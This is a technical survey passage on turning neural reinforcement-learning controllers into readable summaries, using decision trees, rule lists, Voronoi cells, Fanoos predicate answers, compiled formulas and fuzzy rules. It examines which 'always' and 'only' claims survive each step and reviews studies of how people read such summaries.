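ORCAID's models are the smallest of the three in every task. The Mountain Car network has about 174,000 weights and biases, while ORCAID's surrogate for it has a size of 24. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also claim that ORCAID represents the controllers more accurately than the other methods, but in the table Cubist has a lower error than ORCAID in seven of the nine tasks and ties with it in another. They used language models rather than people to judge how easy the rules are to understand.

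The program also uses the rules to search for weaknesses in the original networks. Many of the simulated bodies are symmetric, so a rule that works when the body bends one way may also work when it bends the other way. The program mirrors a rule's region by reversing the sign of one or more inputs in its conditions. It then lets the rule override the network in the mirrored region and measures the return. This raised the return by up to 8.2% for Lunar Lander, but found no improvement for Reacher. For Half Cheetah, plain trees led to improvements slightly more often than the rules did.

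A higher return shows that the override helps, though the largest of many measured gains tends to be an overestimate. A higher return does not necessarily show that the network failed to learn the symmetry. The program reverses signs in the conditions but leaves the formula unchanged, so a constant push to the left still pushes left in the mirrored region, where a true mirror image would push right.

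### When agreement and return diverge

The surrogate closest to the network can still be much worse at the task. In Hopper, where a one-legged body has to hop forwards, the plain tree had an error of 56 and earned 17% of the network's return. RuleFit, which adds rules as extra terms to one formula for the whole space, had an error of 77 but earned 85%. In Inverted Double Pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error, but one earned 103% and the other 69%. Average error doesn't show which states the errors occur in or whether they build up over time.

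SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, fits a simple model to states near the borders between actions. To find these states, it first computes Shapley values for each state, which divide the network's output among the inputs. An input's share is the average change in the output when its value becomes known, taken over the different sets of inputs that may already be known. SILVER then groups states with similar Shapley values and finds states that lie between two groups. The original method works only for two actions, because it infers the action from the nearest group.

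Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER to more actions by looking up the network's own action at each border state. They tested it on two video games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, and there is one border state to learn from for each pair. Road Runner has 18 actions and therefore 153 border states. They measured fidelity as the share of states over 100 episodes in which the imitation and the network gave the same action.

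One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man matched its network in 82.9% of states but played poorly. A decision tree for Road Runner matched its network in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the network. Some of the 18 actions may have the same effect in a given situation, so the tree and the network may behave more alike than 54.7% suggests. Even so, the tree's leaves don't reliably predict what the network will do. They are also hard to read, because the inputs are 16 numbers that another network extracts from the screen, and a typical test in the tree is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283.

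Pruning a tree can make it differ more from the network it imitates. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, train trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then prune them. Some cuts, such as merging two sibling leaves with the same action, do not change what the tree does. Their main method removes the parts that the tree uses least, runs the pruned tree and accepts the change if the return stays above a limit. It does not check whether the pruned tree still agrees with the network, so a rule for a rare emergency could disappear if that emergency does not occur in the test runs.

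One of Ringer and Tokic's trees for Lunar Lander earned an average return of 233 before any pruning, while the network it imitated earned 149. They suggest that the network was overfitted and the simpler tree generalised better. If so, the tree earned more because it behaved differently from the network in some states. For another Lunar Lander controller, the return was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116 and 206.4 with 32. Returns varied so much between runs that these figures give only a rough idea of how many leaves the task needs.

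### Cells around reference points

A region can also be a Voronoi cell, which consists of all the states closer to one reference point than to any other. With straight-line distance, the borders between cells are flat, so each cell is a polytope. In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) give each cell a linear formula for the action. Their program adds a reference point where a formula's error grows too large and merges neighbouring cells with similar formulas.

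In one test, an agent crosses a square to reach a goal while avoiding a pit in the middle. The network scored 16.6 on average and the surrogates 12.7. One surrogate with 13 cells mostly moved in the same directions as the network but failed to avoid the pit from several positions in the part of the space that a reader would care about most.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the controller's critic, a second network that estimates Q-values, to decide where to add cells. The program computes the Q-value of the surrogate's action in each state, takes the states with the lowest values and places new reference points among them. The table compares this with placing the points at random:

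| Task | Return of the network | Critic-driven: return (cells) | Random: return (cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the square | 15.2 | 13.5 (3.6) | 13.4 (6.4) |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 (5.8) | 91.9 (14.4) |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 (55.9) | 160.8 (152.0) |
| Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 (116.7) | 195.1 (363.8) |

The critic mainly reduces the number of cells. It clearly raises the return only for Bipedal Walker, where the surrogate's return is still far below the network's. This may be partly because a low Q-value does not always mean the surrogate chose badly. A lander that is about to crash has low Q-values for every action, including the network's. VIPER avoids this problem by comparing the values of different actions in the same state.

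A surrogate with few cells can be easy to follow. One surrogate for Mountain Car has three. In the middle cell, the force is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567. At position x = −0.573, near the bottom of the valley, this force pushes a stationary car left, but pushes it right if it is already moving right faster than about 0.013. In the left cell, the force turns the car back towards the valley once it has climbed high enough. In the right cell, the force is always 1, the maximum to the right. Together, the three cells describe a car that rocks left to gain speed and then drives up the hill.

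The cells are harder to describe, because whether a state belongs to one depends on its distance to the neighbouring reference points as well as to the cell's own. In both papers, Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that readers may find the borders hard to interpret.

### Trees that match a controller exactly

A tree can also reproduce a controller without error if it keeps splitting until no leaf contains states with different actions. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) does this for controllers given as a table of states and permitted actions. These controllers are permissive, meaning they may allow several actions in one state. The program stops splitting when all the states in a leaf have the same set of permitted actions, so the leaf's statement holds for every state in the table that falls in that leaf.

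The main example is a car that must never hit the vehicle ahead but should stay close to it. The original table has 300,000 lines. An exact tree with standard kinds of cuts has 987 nodes, which is still too many to read. Determinization reduces the tree to three nodes. It lets the program stop splitting as soon as all the states in a leaf share at least one permitted action, and the program drops the other actions.

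Suppose a car's controller allows only slowing down at short distances; slowing down or coasting at medium distances; and slowing down, coasting or speeding up at long distances. An exact tree needs three leaves. After determinization, one leaf is enough because the controller allows slowing down at every distance. This is safe, but the car slows to its minimum speed and never speeds up to close the gap. Ashok and colleagues warn that determinization can also break a guarantee that the system will reach a target, because it may keep only an action that leaves the system where it is.

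Deriving the tree's tests from the equations of motion gave a better solution for the car. The resulting tree has 11 nodes, keeps every permitted action, and helped reveal a bug in the model.

Permissive controllers are also common in safety systems. A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions and lets a learned controller choose among the rest. Because it permits every safe action, an exact tree for it is often too large to read. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the permitted actions and divides the explanation among several trees. The first tree sorts states by risk, for instance marking distances from 3 to 10 metres as critical. A second tree covers only the states in the leaf that contains the current state, and could show that braking is the only safe action below 5 metres.

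A neural controller that takes a single action in each state has no extra actions to drop. An engineer using dtControl on such a controller would have to list its actions at a finite set of states, and the tree would be exact only at those states.

Chang and colleagues avoid this limitation in *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* by building the tree from the network's weights. They convert ReLU controllers with discrete actions into equivalent soft decision trees, whose nodes test weighted sums of the inputs. For the braking controller, the tree first tests whether v is above d, which determines whether the first unit is on. If v is not above d, the controller does not brake. Otherwise, the tree tests whether v + d is above 1, which determines whether the second unit is on. The action then depends on whether v is above 3d − 0.8 if the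 second unit is on, or above d + 0.1 if it is off.

This tree has five leaves and agrees with the network at every point of the square. A shorter tree with three leaves also does, because the controller brakes exactly when v is above both d + 0.1 and 3d − 0.8. In larger networks, removing branches that no input can reach also shortens the tree. But a tree that follows the units one by one can grow as quickly as an exact list of polytopes.

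### Running the surrogate in place of the network

An engineer can also discard the network and let the surrogate control the machine. Each leaf then describes exactly what the running program does, however closely the surrogate matched the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest using their rules this way. Small trees are also easier to verify than networks and can run on simpler hardware. dtControl, for example, can write a tree as if-else statements in C.

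An engineer who replaces the network with the surrogate accepts any loss in performance. The two-rule Mountain Car controller lost none. For Bipedal Walker, the critic-driven cells lost more than a quarter of the return, and one of the trees that Ringer and Tokic trained for a walking robot scored 1,815, compared with 3,917 for its network. An average can also hide rare failures, so the surrogate needs its own safety checks, and any proof about the original network no longer applies.

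A summary that replaces the network can also be long. For Half Cheetah, ORCAID's rules lose 22% of the return and still contain more than 3,000 coefficients and conditions.

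## Turning many regions into a few sentences

A correct list of regions can still be too long for an operator to read, like the 677 polytopes that PREMAP returned for one part of Dubins Rejoin. To shorten it, a program can join neighbouring regions and replace their numerical limits with predicates, which are named conditions with exact definitions, such as "speed is high". Both steps can change which inputs the list covers. A summary of regions where the controller always brakes can end up including inputs where it doesn't, and a list that contained every braking input can lose some of them.

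### Joining boxes

Quartering the braking controller's box, with d from 0 to 0.5 and v from 0.5 to 1, gave three regions where the controller always brakes and one mixed region, with d from 0.25 to 0.5 and v from 0.5 to 0.75. The three always-brake quarters form an L, which a program can describe with two boxes. It can join the two quarters with small d and leave the third separate, or join the two with large v and leave a different one separate. If boxes may overlap, it can use both joined boxes, which give the simplest sentence: the controller always brakes when d is at most 0.25 and v is at least 0.5, and also when d is at most 0.5 and v is at least 0.75. All three descriptions cover the same inputs, so two correct summaries of one controller can contain different numbers.

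A single box around the L, with d at most 0.5 and v at least 0.5, is even shorter to describe. But this box includes the mixed quarter, and the controller does not brake in 3% of the box, so we can write that it brakes there "usually (97% of the area)" but not "always".

If a summary says the controller takes an action only in the listed boxes, enlarging a box keeps the claim true but makes it less informative, while dropping a box can make it false. If the summary says the controller always takes the action in those boxes, dropping a box is safe, but enlarging one can make the claim false. Merging small boxes into a larger one preserves both kinds of claim only when the small boxes fill the larger one completely.

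Bayani and Mitsch point out that merging regions into the fewest possible boxes is NP-hard in general. Programs therefore usually merge greedily, joining whichever boxes fit together at the moment. This can leave more boxes than necessary, even on a small grid. For example, nine equal squares in a three-by-three grid form one large square. Suppose a program first joins the left two squares of the top row, the upper two of the right column, the right two of the bottom row and the lower two of the left column. No two pieces among these four pairs and the middle square form a box, so pairwise merging stops at five boxes instead of one.

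Fanoos also merges boxes greedily, using shortcuts such as looking up which boxes share corners and limiting the computing time. It joins boxes if together they fill a larger box to within a small numerical tolerance. The larger box can therefore include thin gaps that the original boxes didn't cover, which can make an always-claim false but not an only-claim.

### From a question to a set of boxes

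Fanoos begins with a question that the user builds from predicates. The three basic forms are:

| Question | What the answer describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When do you …? | Inputs that could lead to the behaviour | When do you move at low speed or steer to the left? |
| What do you do when …? | Outputs that could follow from the situation | What do you do when moving toward the target position? |
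| What are the circumstances in which …? | Combinations of inputs and outputs | What are the circumstances in which you are close to the target position and steer close to the centre? |

Each form also has a version with "usually". The engineer supplies a library of predicates, each with an exact definition. A definition can come from data. For example, "high" could mean the top 10% of recorded speeds, so the same word can stand for different speeds on different machines.

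To answer a "When do you" question, Fanoos first halves the range of every input, which gives 2ⁿ boxes for n inputs. For each box, it computes bounds on the output by interval propagation and uses a solver to check whether anything within those bounds fits the question. If nothing does, it discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box along its longest side, measured relative to that input's full range, and checks the pieces. It usually cuts a box in two, but with probability 0.2 it cuts it in three. It stops cutting when every side is below a threshold that the user sets at the start, and it keeps the boxes of that size that it could not rule out.

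If a user asks "When do you brake?" with a limit of a quarter of each range, and every cut is a halving, the braking controller's input square is split into 16 small squares. Interval propagation proves that the controller never brakes in seven of them. Fanoos keeps the other nine, and its answer doesn't distinguish the two where the controller provably always brakes from the seven that are undecided. The nine squares have a total area of 0.5625, and the controller brakes on 60% of that area.

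The nine squares form an outer approximation, so the answer is an only-statement, even though the question sounds like a request for an always-statement.

### Choosing predicates to cover the boxes

Suppose the library for the braking controller contains five predicates. The obstacle is "near" if d is at most 0.25, "close" if d is at most 0.5 and "in range" if d is at most 0.75. The car is "moving" if v is at least 0.25 and "fast" if v is at least 0.5.

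For each box, Fanoos lists the predicates that hold everywhere in it. To find them, it quickly tests candidates on random points, then has a solver check those that pass. Some fit the box only loosely. In the square with d from 0 to 0.25 and v from 0.25 to 0.5, "near", "close" and "in range" are all true. To find the tightest, Fanoos draws random points outside the box, at growing distances, and keeps the predicates that fail first. "Near" fails just past d = 0.25, while "close" holds until d = 0.5, so Fanoos keeps "near". It continues outwards until it has a predicate for every input or reaches the last distance. If it finds no suitable predicate, it writes out the box's numerical limits instead.

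The remaining task is a version of set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible so that together they contain every item. Here the items are boxes, and each box has several inputs that need a condition. Fanoos chooses one predicate at a time and always takes the one with the highest score:

score of p = number of boxes that have p on their list and have at least one input in p that no chosen predicate constrains yet.

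If the outward sampling reaches far enough, "fast" appears on the lists for six of the nine squares, "near" on four, "close" on three, and "in range" and "moving" on two each. Fanoos therefore chooses "fast" first. It then chooses "near", which still scores 4 because "fast" does not restrict distance. A predicate such as "very fast" would now score 0 in any square that "fast" already covers. Fanoos also chooses the other three predicates, since some squares still lack a condition on distance or speed.

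Combining the chosen predicates square by square gives six different combinations, more than the reader needs. Fanoos then makes a second greedy pass, which counts a combination as covering every box where it is true, not just those where it is the tightest. "Close and moving" is true in six squares, and so is "in range and fast". Together with "near", they cover all nine. A solver then removes any condition that the others make redundant. It also checks whether several conditions together cover a box that none of them covers alone.

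Fanoos prints the result as a list of alternatives with two numbers in front of each. The first is the share of the boxes' volume that only this alternative covers, and the second is the total share it covers. It sorts by the first number and uses the second to break ties. For the braking controller, the list would be:

| Only this alternative | Total | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 67% | In range and fast |
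| 11% | 67% | Close and moving |
| 11% | 44% | Near |

In this example, the conditions cover exactly the nine squares. With a less suitable library of predicates they would cover more, because Fanoos requires only that a predicate be true throughout a box, and the predicate may also be true far outside it. If the controller brakes only in the listed boxes, it is still correct to say that it brakes only where the predicates are true. But even if it always brakes in those boxes, it might not brake everywhere the predicates are true.

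The 67% means that the condition "the obstacle is in range and the car is fast" covers 67% of the volume of the boxes that Fanoos kept, some of which may contain hardly any braking. It is not how often the controller brakes when that condition holds. Bayani and Mitsch compare both numbers to recall, the share of the relevant cases that a rule finds. They leave out the share of a condition's volume that lies in the boxes, since computing it takes considerably more work.

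The order of the list also matters to someone who stops reading early. Fanoos shows five lines at a time, and in one of Bayani and Mitsch's sample sessions, the user stopped after the first five of 32. If each line were an always-statement, those five would be true without the other 27, but an only-statement needs the whole list. A reader who sees only "in range and fast" might conclude that the controller never brakes at lower speeds, but it does brake at d = 0.1, v = 0.3.

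### What Fanoos means by "usually"

For "usually" questions, Fanoos replaces the solver's first check with random sampling. It keeps a box if the condition is true for at least one sampled input, which excludes boxes where the condition is true only on an infinitely thin set, such as a single edge.

"Usually" here is much weaker than the ordinary meaning of the word. In the square where d and v both run from 0.5 to 0.75, the controller brakes only in a corner covering about 0.7% of the area. A sample of 100 random inputs has about a 49% chance of including at least one from that corner. Fanoos may therefore list the square in answer to "When do you usually brake?" It may also leave the square out, and the answer then misses some braking inputs. So the answer doesn't guarantee that the controller always brakes in the listed regions, that it brakes only there, or that it brakes for any known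 share of the inputs in them.

Fanoos samples uniformly within the boxes. Bayani and Mitsch note that users could supply a different distribution, such as an estimate of the inputs that typically occur. That would make the sampling more realistic, but one hit would still be enough to keep a box.

### Asking for more or less detail

After Fanoos answers, the user can ask for a more or less abstract answer. Fanoos then changes its settings, mainly the size at which it stops cutting boxes, and answers again. It may also merge boxes or, for a more abstract answer, accept looser predicates where it would otherwise print numbers. Users can go back to an earlier answer or have Fanoos leave out a particular predicate. An optional function learns from earlier sessions which predicate to leave out.

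For the braking controller, raising the limit from a quarter to a half of each range leaves three large squares instead of nine small ones. The sentence "it brakes only when d is at most 0.5 or v is at least 0.5" describes them. It is shorter than the previous answer and still true, but the controller brakes on only 45% of the area it describes. Each request for more abstraction can weaken the claim without making it false.

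Bayani and Mitsch tested whether the answers change in the requested direction. One of their two models was a neural network that balances two poles, joined end to end, on a moving cart. It has seven inputs, and its library contained 78 predicates. The other was a polynomial model of processor usage with five inputs and 60 predicates. A program generated more than 130 interactions, choosing the questions and the requests for more or less detail at random. The table gives the median change after a request:

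| Model and request | Boxes | Alternatives in the answer | Named predicates | Numerical boxes in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poles, less abstract | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Poles, more abstract | −16 | −2.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Processor, less abstract | +8,417.5 | +7 | +1 | +2 |
| Processor, more abstract | −8,678 | −7.5 | −1 | −2 |

Every median moved in the expected direction. The change in the number of boxes is weak evidence, because Fanoos responds to a request partly by changing the size of its boxes. The shorter answers are better evidence, because their length also depends on merging and on the choice of predicates. For the processor model, removing thousands of boxes shortened the median answer by only 7.5 alternatives, so most of the compression comes from the choice of predicates.

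The wording also changed a great deal. For the pole controller, a median of 5.6% of the predicates used in either answer appeared in both. Bayani and Mitsch see this as a sign that Fanoos does more than add or remove phrases. It could also burden an engineer, who may ask for slightly more detail, get an answer in almost entirely new terms, and have to work out how it relates to the old one.

The researchers also labelled each predicate as more or less abstract and counted how often each kind appeared in the answers. The share of more abstract predicates rose when the program requested more abstraction, as it should, but the median share of less abstract ones did not change for either model. The researchers treat these labels with caution, because abstract words do not necessarily make an abstract sentence. No people took part in the tests, so a user study would be needed to find out whether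 readers understand the answers.

### Shortening a record of observed states

Fanoos analyses the controller itself, whereas Hayes and Shah work from a record of what a robot did. Their system answers general and targeted questions about controllers written as ordinary conditions or learned as tables or deep networks. It learns a simpler model of the behaviour from observation, evaluates a set of yes-or-no predicates in the observed states, and looks for a short combination of predicates that picks out the states in question. It then inserts their descriptions into a sentence template.

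The shortening step is Boolean minimization, which finds a shorter formula with the same truth values. Suppose the predicates are "near" (d at most 0.2), "fast" (v at least 0.5) and "very fast" (v at least 0.8), and the record contains braking in two combinations:

- near, fast and very fast
- near, fast and not very fast

The two cases differ only in whether "very fast" holds, so the formula can drop that predicate and become "near and fast". A template can turn this into "I brake when I am near the obstacle and approaching fast". In this case the controller does always brake under those conditions, but the record is a finite sample and could not prove it.

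Boolean minimization preserves both "always" and "only" for the combinations in the record. If a combination is missing from the record, a minimizer can assign it whichever action gives the shorter formula. The sentence then covers situations in which nobody has observed the robot, without indicating which situations those are.

Predicates that depend on one another cause a further difficulty. Anything very fast is also fast, so "fast and very fast" could be shortened to "very fast", but a minimizer that treats the two predicates as independent cannot do this. Bayani and Mitsch question whether Hayes and Shah's system handles such dependencies properly, and they doubt that experts could list them all by hand. Fanoos avoids this problem by giving the solver the predicates' exact definitions. Bayani and Mitsch also object that Hayes and Shah's system cannot offer a different kind of explanation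 if the first is unsatisfactory, and that learning a simpler model from samples cannot guarantee fidelity to the original.

### Counting with a compiled formula

Researchers can also use a record of states and actions to calculate proportions, such as how often a traffic light gives green to one road when cars are waiting on the other. Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues (2020) do this in *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation* for a simulated crossing with four incoming roads. They separate the left-turn lane on each road from the traffic going straight on, which gives eight streams, and divide each stream into cells. The controller's inputs indicate whether each cell contains a vehicle. Its network has five hidden layers of 400 units and selects one of four light settings, each lasting ten seconds.

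Each recorded state and the action taken in it become one combination of true and false values. Joining these combinations with "or" gives a long formula that describes the record exactly. Knowledge compilation rewrites this formula once into a form that makes later questions quick to answer. In the form used here, parts joined by "and" share no variables, and alternatives joined by "or" contradict each other. Counting correctly also requires the alternatives to mention the same variables.

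A crossing with two inputs shows how the counting works. Let n mean that a car is waiting on the north–south road, e that one is waiting on the east–west road, and g that the north–south road gets green. Suppose the record shows g in every state except the one with e true and n false. The compiled formula is

(n and g and (e or not e)) or (not n and ((e and not g) or (not e and g))).

Replacing every variable with 1, every "and" with multiplication and every "or" with addition counts the cases the formula allows. The result is 1·1·(1 + 1) + 1·(1·1 + 1·1) = 4, one for each possible state. Setting e to 1 and "not e" to 0 counts only the states with a car on the east–west road, which gives 2. Also setting "not g" to 0 leaves 1, so the north–south road gets green in half of the states with e true. The same calculation for n gives 2 out of 2, so the north–south road gets green in every recorded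 state with n true.

The compilation may take a lot of computing, but the time to answer each question then grows only polynomially with the size of the compiled formula. Because the rewriting is exact, it preserves any "always" or "only" that holds in the record, but it cannot extend them to states outside the record. With ten cells in each of the eight streams, there would be 2⁸⁰ possible states, about 10²⁴, and a simulation can visit only a minute fraction of them.

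In these shares, a state that occurred a thousand times counts no more than one that occurred once, because adding the same combination to a formula twice does not change the formula. If cars wait on both roads in 90% of the moments when e is true, the north–south road would get green at 90% of those moments, but the calculated share is still 50%. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues call the result a probability, which is correct only if every distinct recorded state is equally likely.

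The method also needs inputs with a finite number of values. For the braking controller, an engineer would first have to divide distance and speed into intervals. An interval that crosses the braking border could then appear in the record with both actions, and no formula over those intervals could separate the two actions.

### Rules with blurred borders

Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, use a surrogate made of fuzzy rules, such as "if the angular velocity is high and the angle is low, then the force is …". In fuzzy logic, a value can belong to a category to any degree between 0 and 1. With the membership function they give as an example, the degree is exp(−(x − c)²), where c is the category's centre. The surrogate multiplies the degrees for all the conditions in a rule, scales the products so that they add up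 to 1 across the rules, and uses them as weights:

output = w₁(x)·f₁(x) + w₂(x)·f₂(x) + …,

where each f is a linear formula in the inputs.

Such a rule doesn't have a separate region of the input space, because it overlaps with other rules. Suppose a controller has one input, x, and two rules, "low" centred at 0 and "high" centred at 1. At x = 0, the most typical low value, the rules apply to degrees 1 and 0.37, so the "high" rule still determines 27% of the output. A sentence like "whenever x is low, the controller does this" therefore has no exact meaning until somebody decides where "low" ends.

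The framework builds surrogates at several scales. The universe explainer learns from states across the whole input space. A local explainer covers the area around one state and learns in three steps: first from nearby states, then from a mixture of nearby and distant ones, and finally by comparing how the system moves under the surrogate and under the original controller. A domain explainer combines several local explainers to cover a larger part of the space. It can weight them with one set of weights everywhere or a separate set for each fuzzy rule.

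Yin and colleagues tested these on a controller that balances a pole on a cart, using the pole's angle and angular velocity. They took 50 starting states and measured the errors around each. The first column of figures below is the typical error in the force on the cart, and the second is the typical error in the pole's angle when the surrogate controls the cart:

| Surrogate | Error in force | Error in angle |
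|---|---|---|
| Universe | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Local, after the first step | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Local, after the second step | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| Local, after the third step | 2.5 | 0.0012 |
| Domain, same weights everywhere | 11.9 | 0.0012 |
| Domain, different weights for each rule | 1.6 | 0.0007 |

After its first step, the local explainer matches the force about 20 times as closely as the universe explainer, but it reproduces the pole's path slightly less accurately. The pole soon leaves the region where the surrogate was trained. The second step matches the force less closely but makes the path much more accurate.

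The errors are small compared with forces that reach about 20,000. However, the original controller in this test was a fuzzy controller, not a neural network, which made it unusually easy for a fuzzy surrogate to approximate. In the second test, a neural network steered a small wheeled robot around three obstacles. On average, the surrogates accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, depending on the obstacle layout, compared with 24% to 29% for the linear models of LIME, a widely used method for local explanations. But the rules described only how sharply the robot turned, not whether it went left or right.

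The vocabulary of this robot's rules also limits their accuracy. The network receives 14 inputs, which the framework condenses into five features, including the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Two situations can have the same values for all five features but differ in where the other obstacles are. If the robot turns sharply in one and gently in the other, no rule that uses only these features can be right about both.

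### Replacing a formula with one number

The table gives the errors of the surrogates' full formulas, which the user does not see. Yin and colleagues instead show a "decision score" for each rule, which is the average of the surrogate's outputs over the sampled states, weighted by how strongly each state activates the rule. One rule then reads: if the angular velocity is negative and the angle is negative, the force is −21,316.530.

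This number, though given to three decimals, is an average over the states under a rule, not a fixed force or a limit on the force. If a controller pushed left with a force of 1,000 in half of those states and right with a force of 1,000 in the other half, the score would be 0, a force it never applied. The average therefore doesn't justify writing "always" or "only" in a summary, even if the surrogate copied the controller perfectly.

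The loss of detail is large. In the published example of a domain explainer, the printed force rises from about 4,380 to 6,217 when the angular velocity goes from "relatively low" to the middle category and the angle stays in its middle category. If the force rises steadily between these values, a reader who uses the nearest printed value can be wrong by about 900, whereas the best domain surrogates had a typical error of 1.6. A domain explainer that combines ten local ones, each with nine rules, shows the reader nine averages instead of its 369 coefficients.

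The meaning of a category also depends on the scale of the explanation. In a domain or local explanation, "relatively low" means low for that part of the space, so an angular velocity that is relatively low among fast movements may be high for the controller as a whole.

### Letting a language model write the sentences

In the framework, one language model classifies the user's request as being about one state, a domain or the whole controller. Another turns the rules into a report. Yin and colleagues tested the first task with 1,000 generated requests and five small models of up to four billion parameters. The models classified 94.5% to 100% of the requests correctly. All the errors were on requests about domains, of which the weakest model classified 84% correctly. Such an error can lead to a fluent report about the wrong part of the input space.

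The reports are readable, but they can overstate the rules. In the published example for the whole pole controller, GPT-5.2 received the averages and wrote that the controller "consistently applies a strong negative force" when the pole rotates in the negative direction. "Consistently" suggests that the force is always strong, but the averages do not rule out states with a weak force, and one would expect a weak force when the pole is nearly upright and barely moving in that direction.

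Another published report explains the controller's behaviour around a single starting state, but its last sentence describes the strategy as maintaining balance "across a wide range of system states". The language model added both the wide range and the claim that the pole stays balanced. The rules in its prompt cover only the area around that state, and they give forces without showing whether the pole stays up.

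An optional agent answers follow-up questions using only the report. This keeps it from inventing new claims about the controller, but it can't correct an unsupported word already in the report. For example, if a user asks whether the controller always applies a strong force in that situation, the report's unsupported "consistently" suggests that it does.

A fixed template is less pleasant to read, but it adds no quantifier beyond what the engineer wrote. An engineer can write separate templates for "always", "only" and "usually", and have the program choose one based on how it obtained the region. If a language model then rewrites the sentence, the program can keep the quantifier, conditions and scope fixed.

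### Which claims survive

The effect of each step depends on whether it enlarges the described region, shrinks it or abandons exact borders:

| Step | Preserves "always" | Preserves "only" |
|---|---|---|
| Joining boxes that exactly fill a larger one | Yes | Yes |
| Drawing a larger box around several boxes | No | Yes |
| Replacing a box with a predicate that is true throughout it | No | Yes |
| Removing conditions that others make redundant | Yes | Yes |
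| Leaving out some of the alternatives | Yes | No |
| Keeping boxes after one sampled hit (Fanoos, "usually") | No | No |
| Minimizing or compiling a record of states | For recorded states | For recorded states |
| Replacing a fuzzy rule's formula with an average | No | No |
| Free rewording by a language model | Not reliably | Not reliably |

"No" means that the step does not guarantee the claim, though the claim may still be true. An engineer can check it by running a verifier on the finished sentence. For "it brakes when d is at most 0.5 and v is at least 0.5", the verifier would find an exception, so the engineer would have to lower the limit on d, for instance to below 0.4, before the sentence could say "always".

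To test "only", the verifier searches for braking outside the conditions. It could return d = 0.1, v = 0.3, so neither the original sentence nor the corrected one can include the word "only". The three alternatives from the Fanoos example pass this second test but fail the first.

Both searches require conditions with exact boundaries, such as "d is at most 0.25". A verifier cannot check a rule about a "relatively high" angular velocity until an engineer chooses the velocity at which "relatively high" begins.

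## Whether people read the summaries correctly

A verifier can confirm that a sentence is true of the controller, but a reader may still misread it. An operator may need to predict the controller's next action, an engineer to find a fault, and a certifier to judge whether the controller meets a requirement. Researchers can test these abilities by asking people questions with known answers, but they have rarely done so for region summaries. Bayani and Mitsch, for example, tested Fanoos using generated questions, without human participants. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on similar material, such as handmade rules, formal specifications and video clips.

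### Why the length of a summary is only a stand-in

Papers on rule extraction usually report the number of rules, the depth of a tree or the number of parameters. These figures take seconds to compute, and a summary with thousands of rules is certainly harder to read than one with three, but which figure matters depends on the reader's task. In a balanced binary tree with ten levels of questions and 1,024 leaves, a reader can predict the action in one state by answering ten questions, but has to go through all the leaves to find every state in which the controller brakes.

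None of these figures measures what a sentence means. "It always brakes when d is at most 0.2 and v is at least 0.5" and "it brakes only when d is below 0.6 and v is above 0.1" each contain two conditions and two numbers, but only the first lets an operator know when to rely on the brakes.

Using conditions that people like less can even lower the count. ORCAID's tilted cuts keep its rules short, but *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites 2004 work by Hayete and Bienkowska in which people preferred trees without tilted cuts.

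### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues measured how different kinds of complexity affect readers. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand, so no learned controller was involved, but the format resembles a list of regions with an action for each. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants did three tasks, which for the braking controller would be:

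- predicting whether it brakes at a given distance and speed
- checking whether the summary agrees with somebody's claim that it brakes there
- deciding whether the answer would change if the speed were different

The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive. New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the rules used repeatedly, slowed these readers the most. Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time taken to answer correctly, while each additional line added about one second. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect. The third task took between 9 and 21 seconds longer than the first, and people got it wrong more often.

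Readers were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules named a concept and defined it separately than when they spelled it out in place. This matters for summaries built from predicates, because replacing "d is at most 0.25" with "near" makes a sentence shorter, but a new reader has to look up what "near" means. An engineer who works with the same machine every week would learn the word once, whereas Lage and colleagues' participants saw a different alien in every question.

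None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest that this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed participants down instead of causing errors. Selection may also have contributed, because the researchers excluded more than half of the recruits, nearly all for failing the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already read such rules.

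### Judging whether a rule guarantees success

A certifier has a harder task than the people in those experiments, because a requirement concerns every situation a rule allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this kind of judgement with 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. The participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold at certain times. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for the blue team, at least one would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

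On average, participants answered 45% of their 30 questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Siu and colleagues showed participants specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on how accurately they judged the specifications. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, although all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

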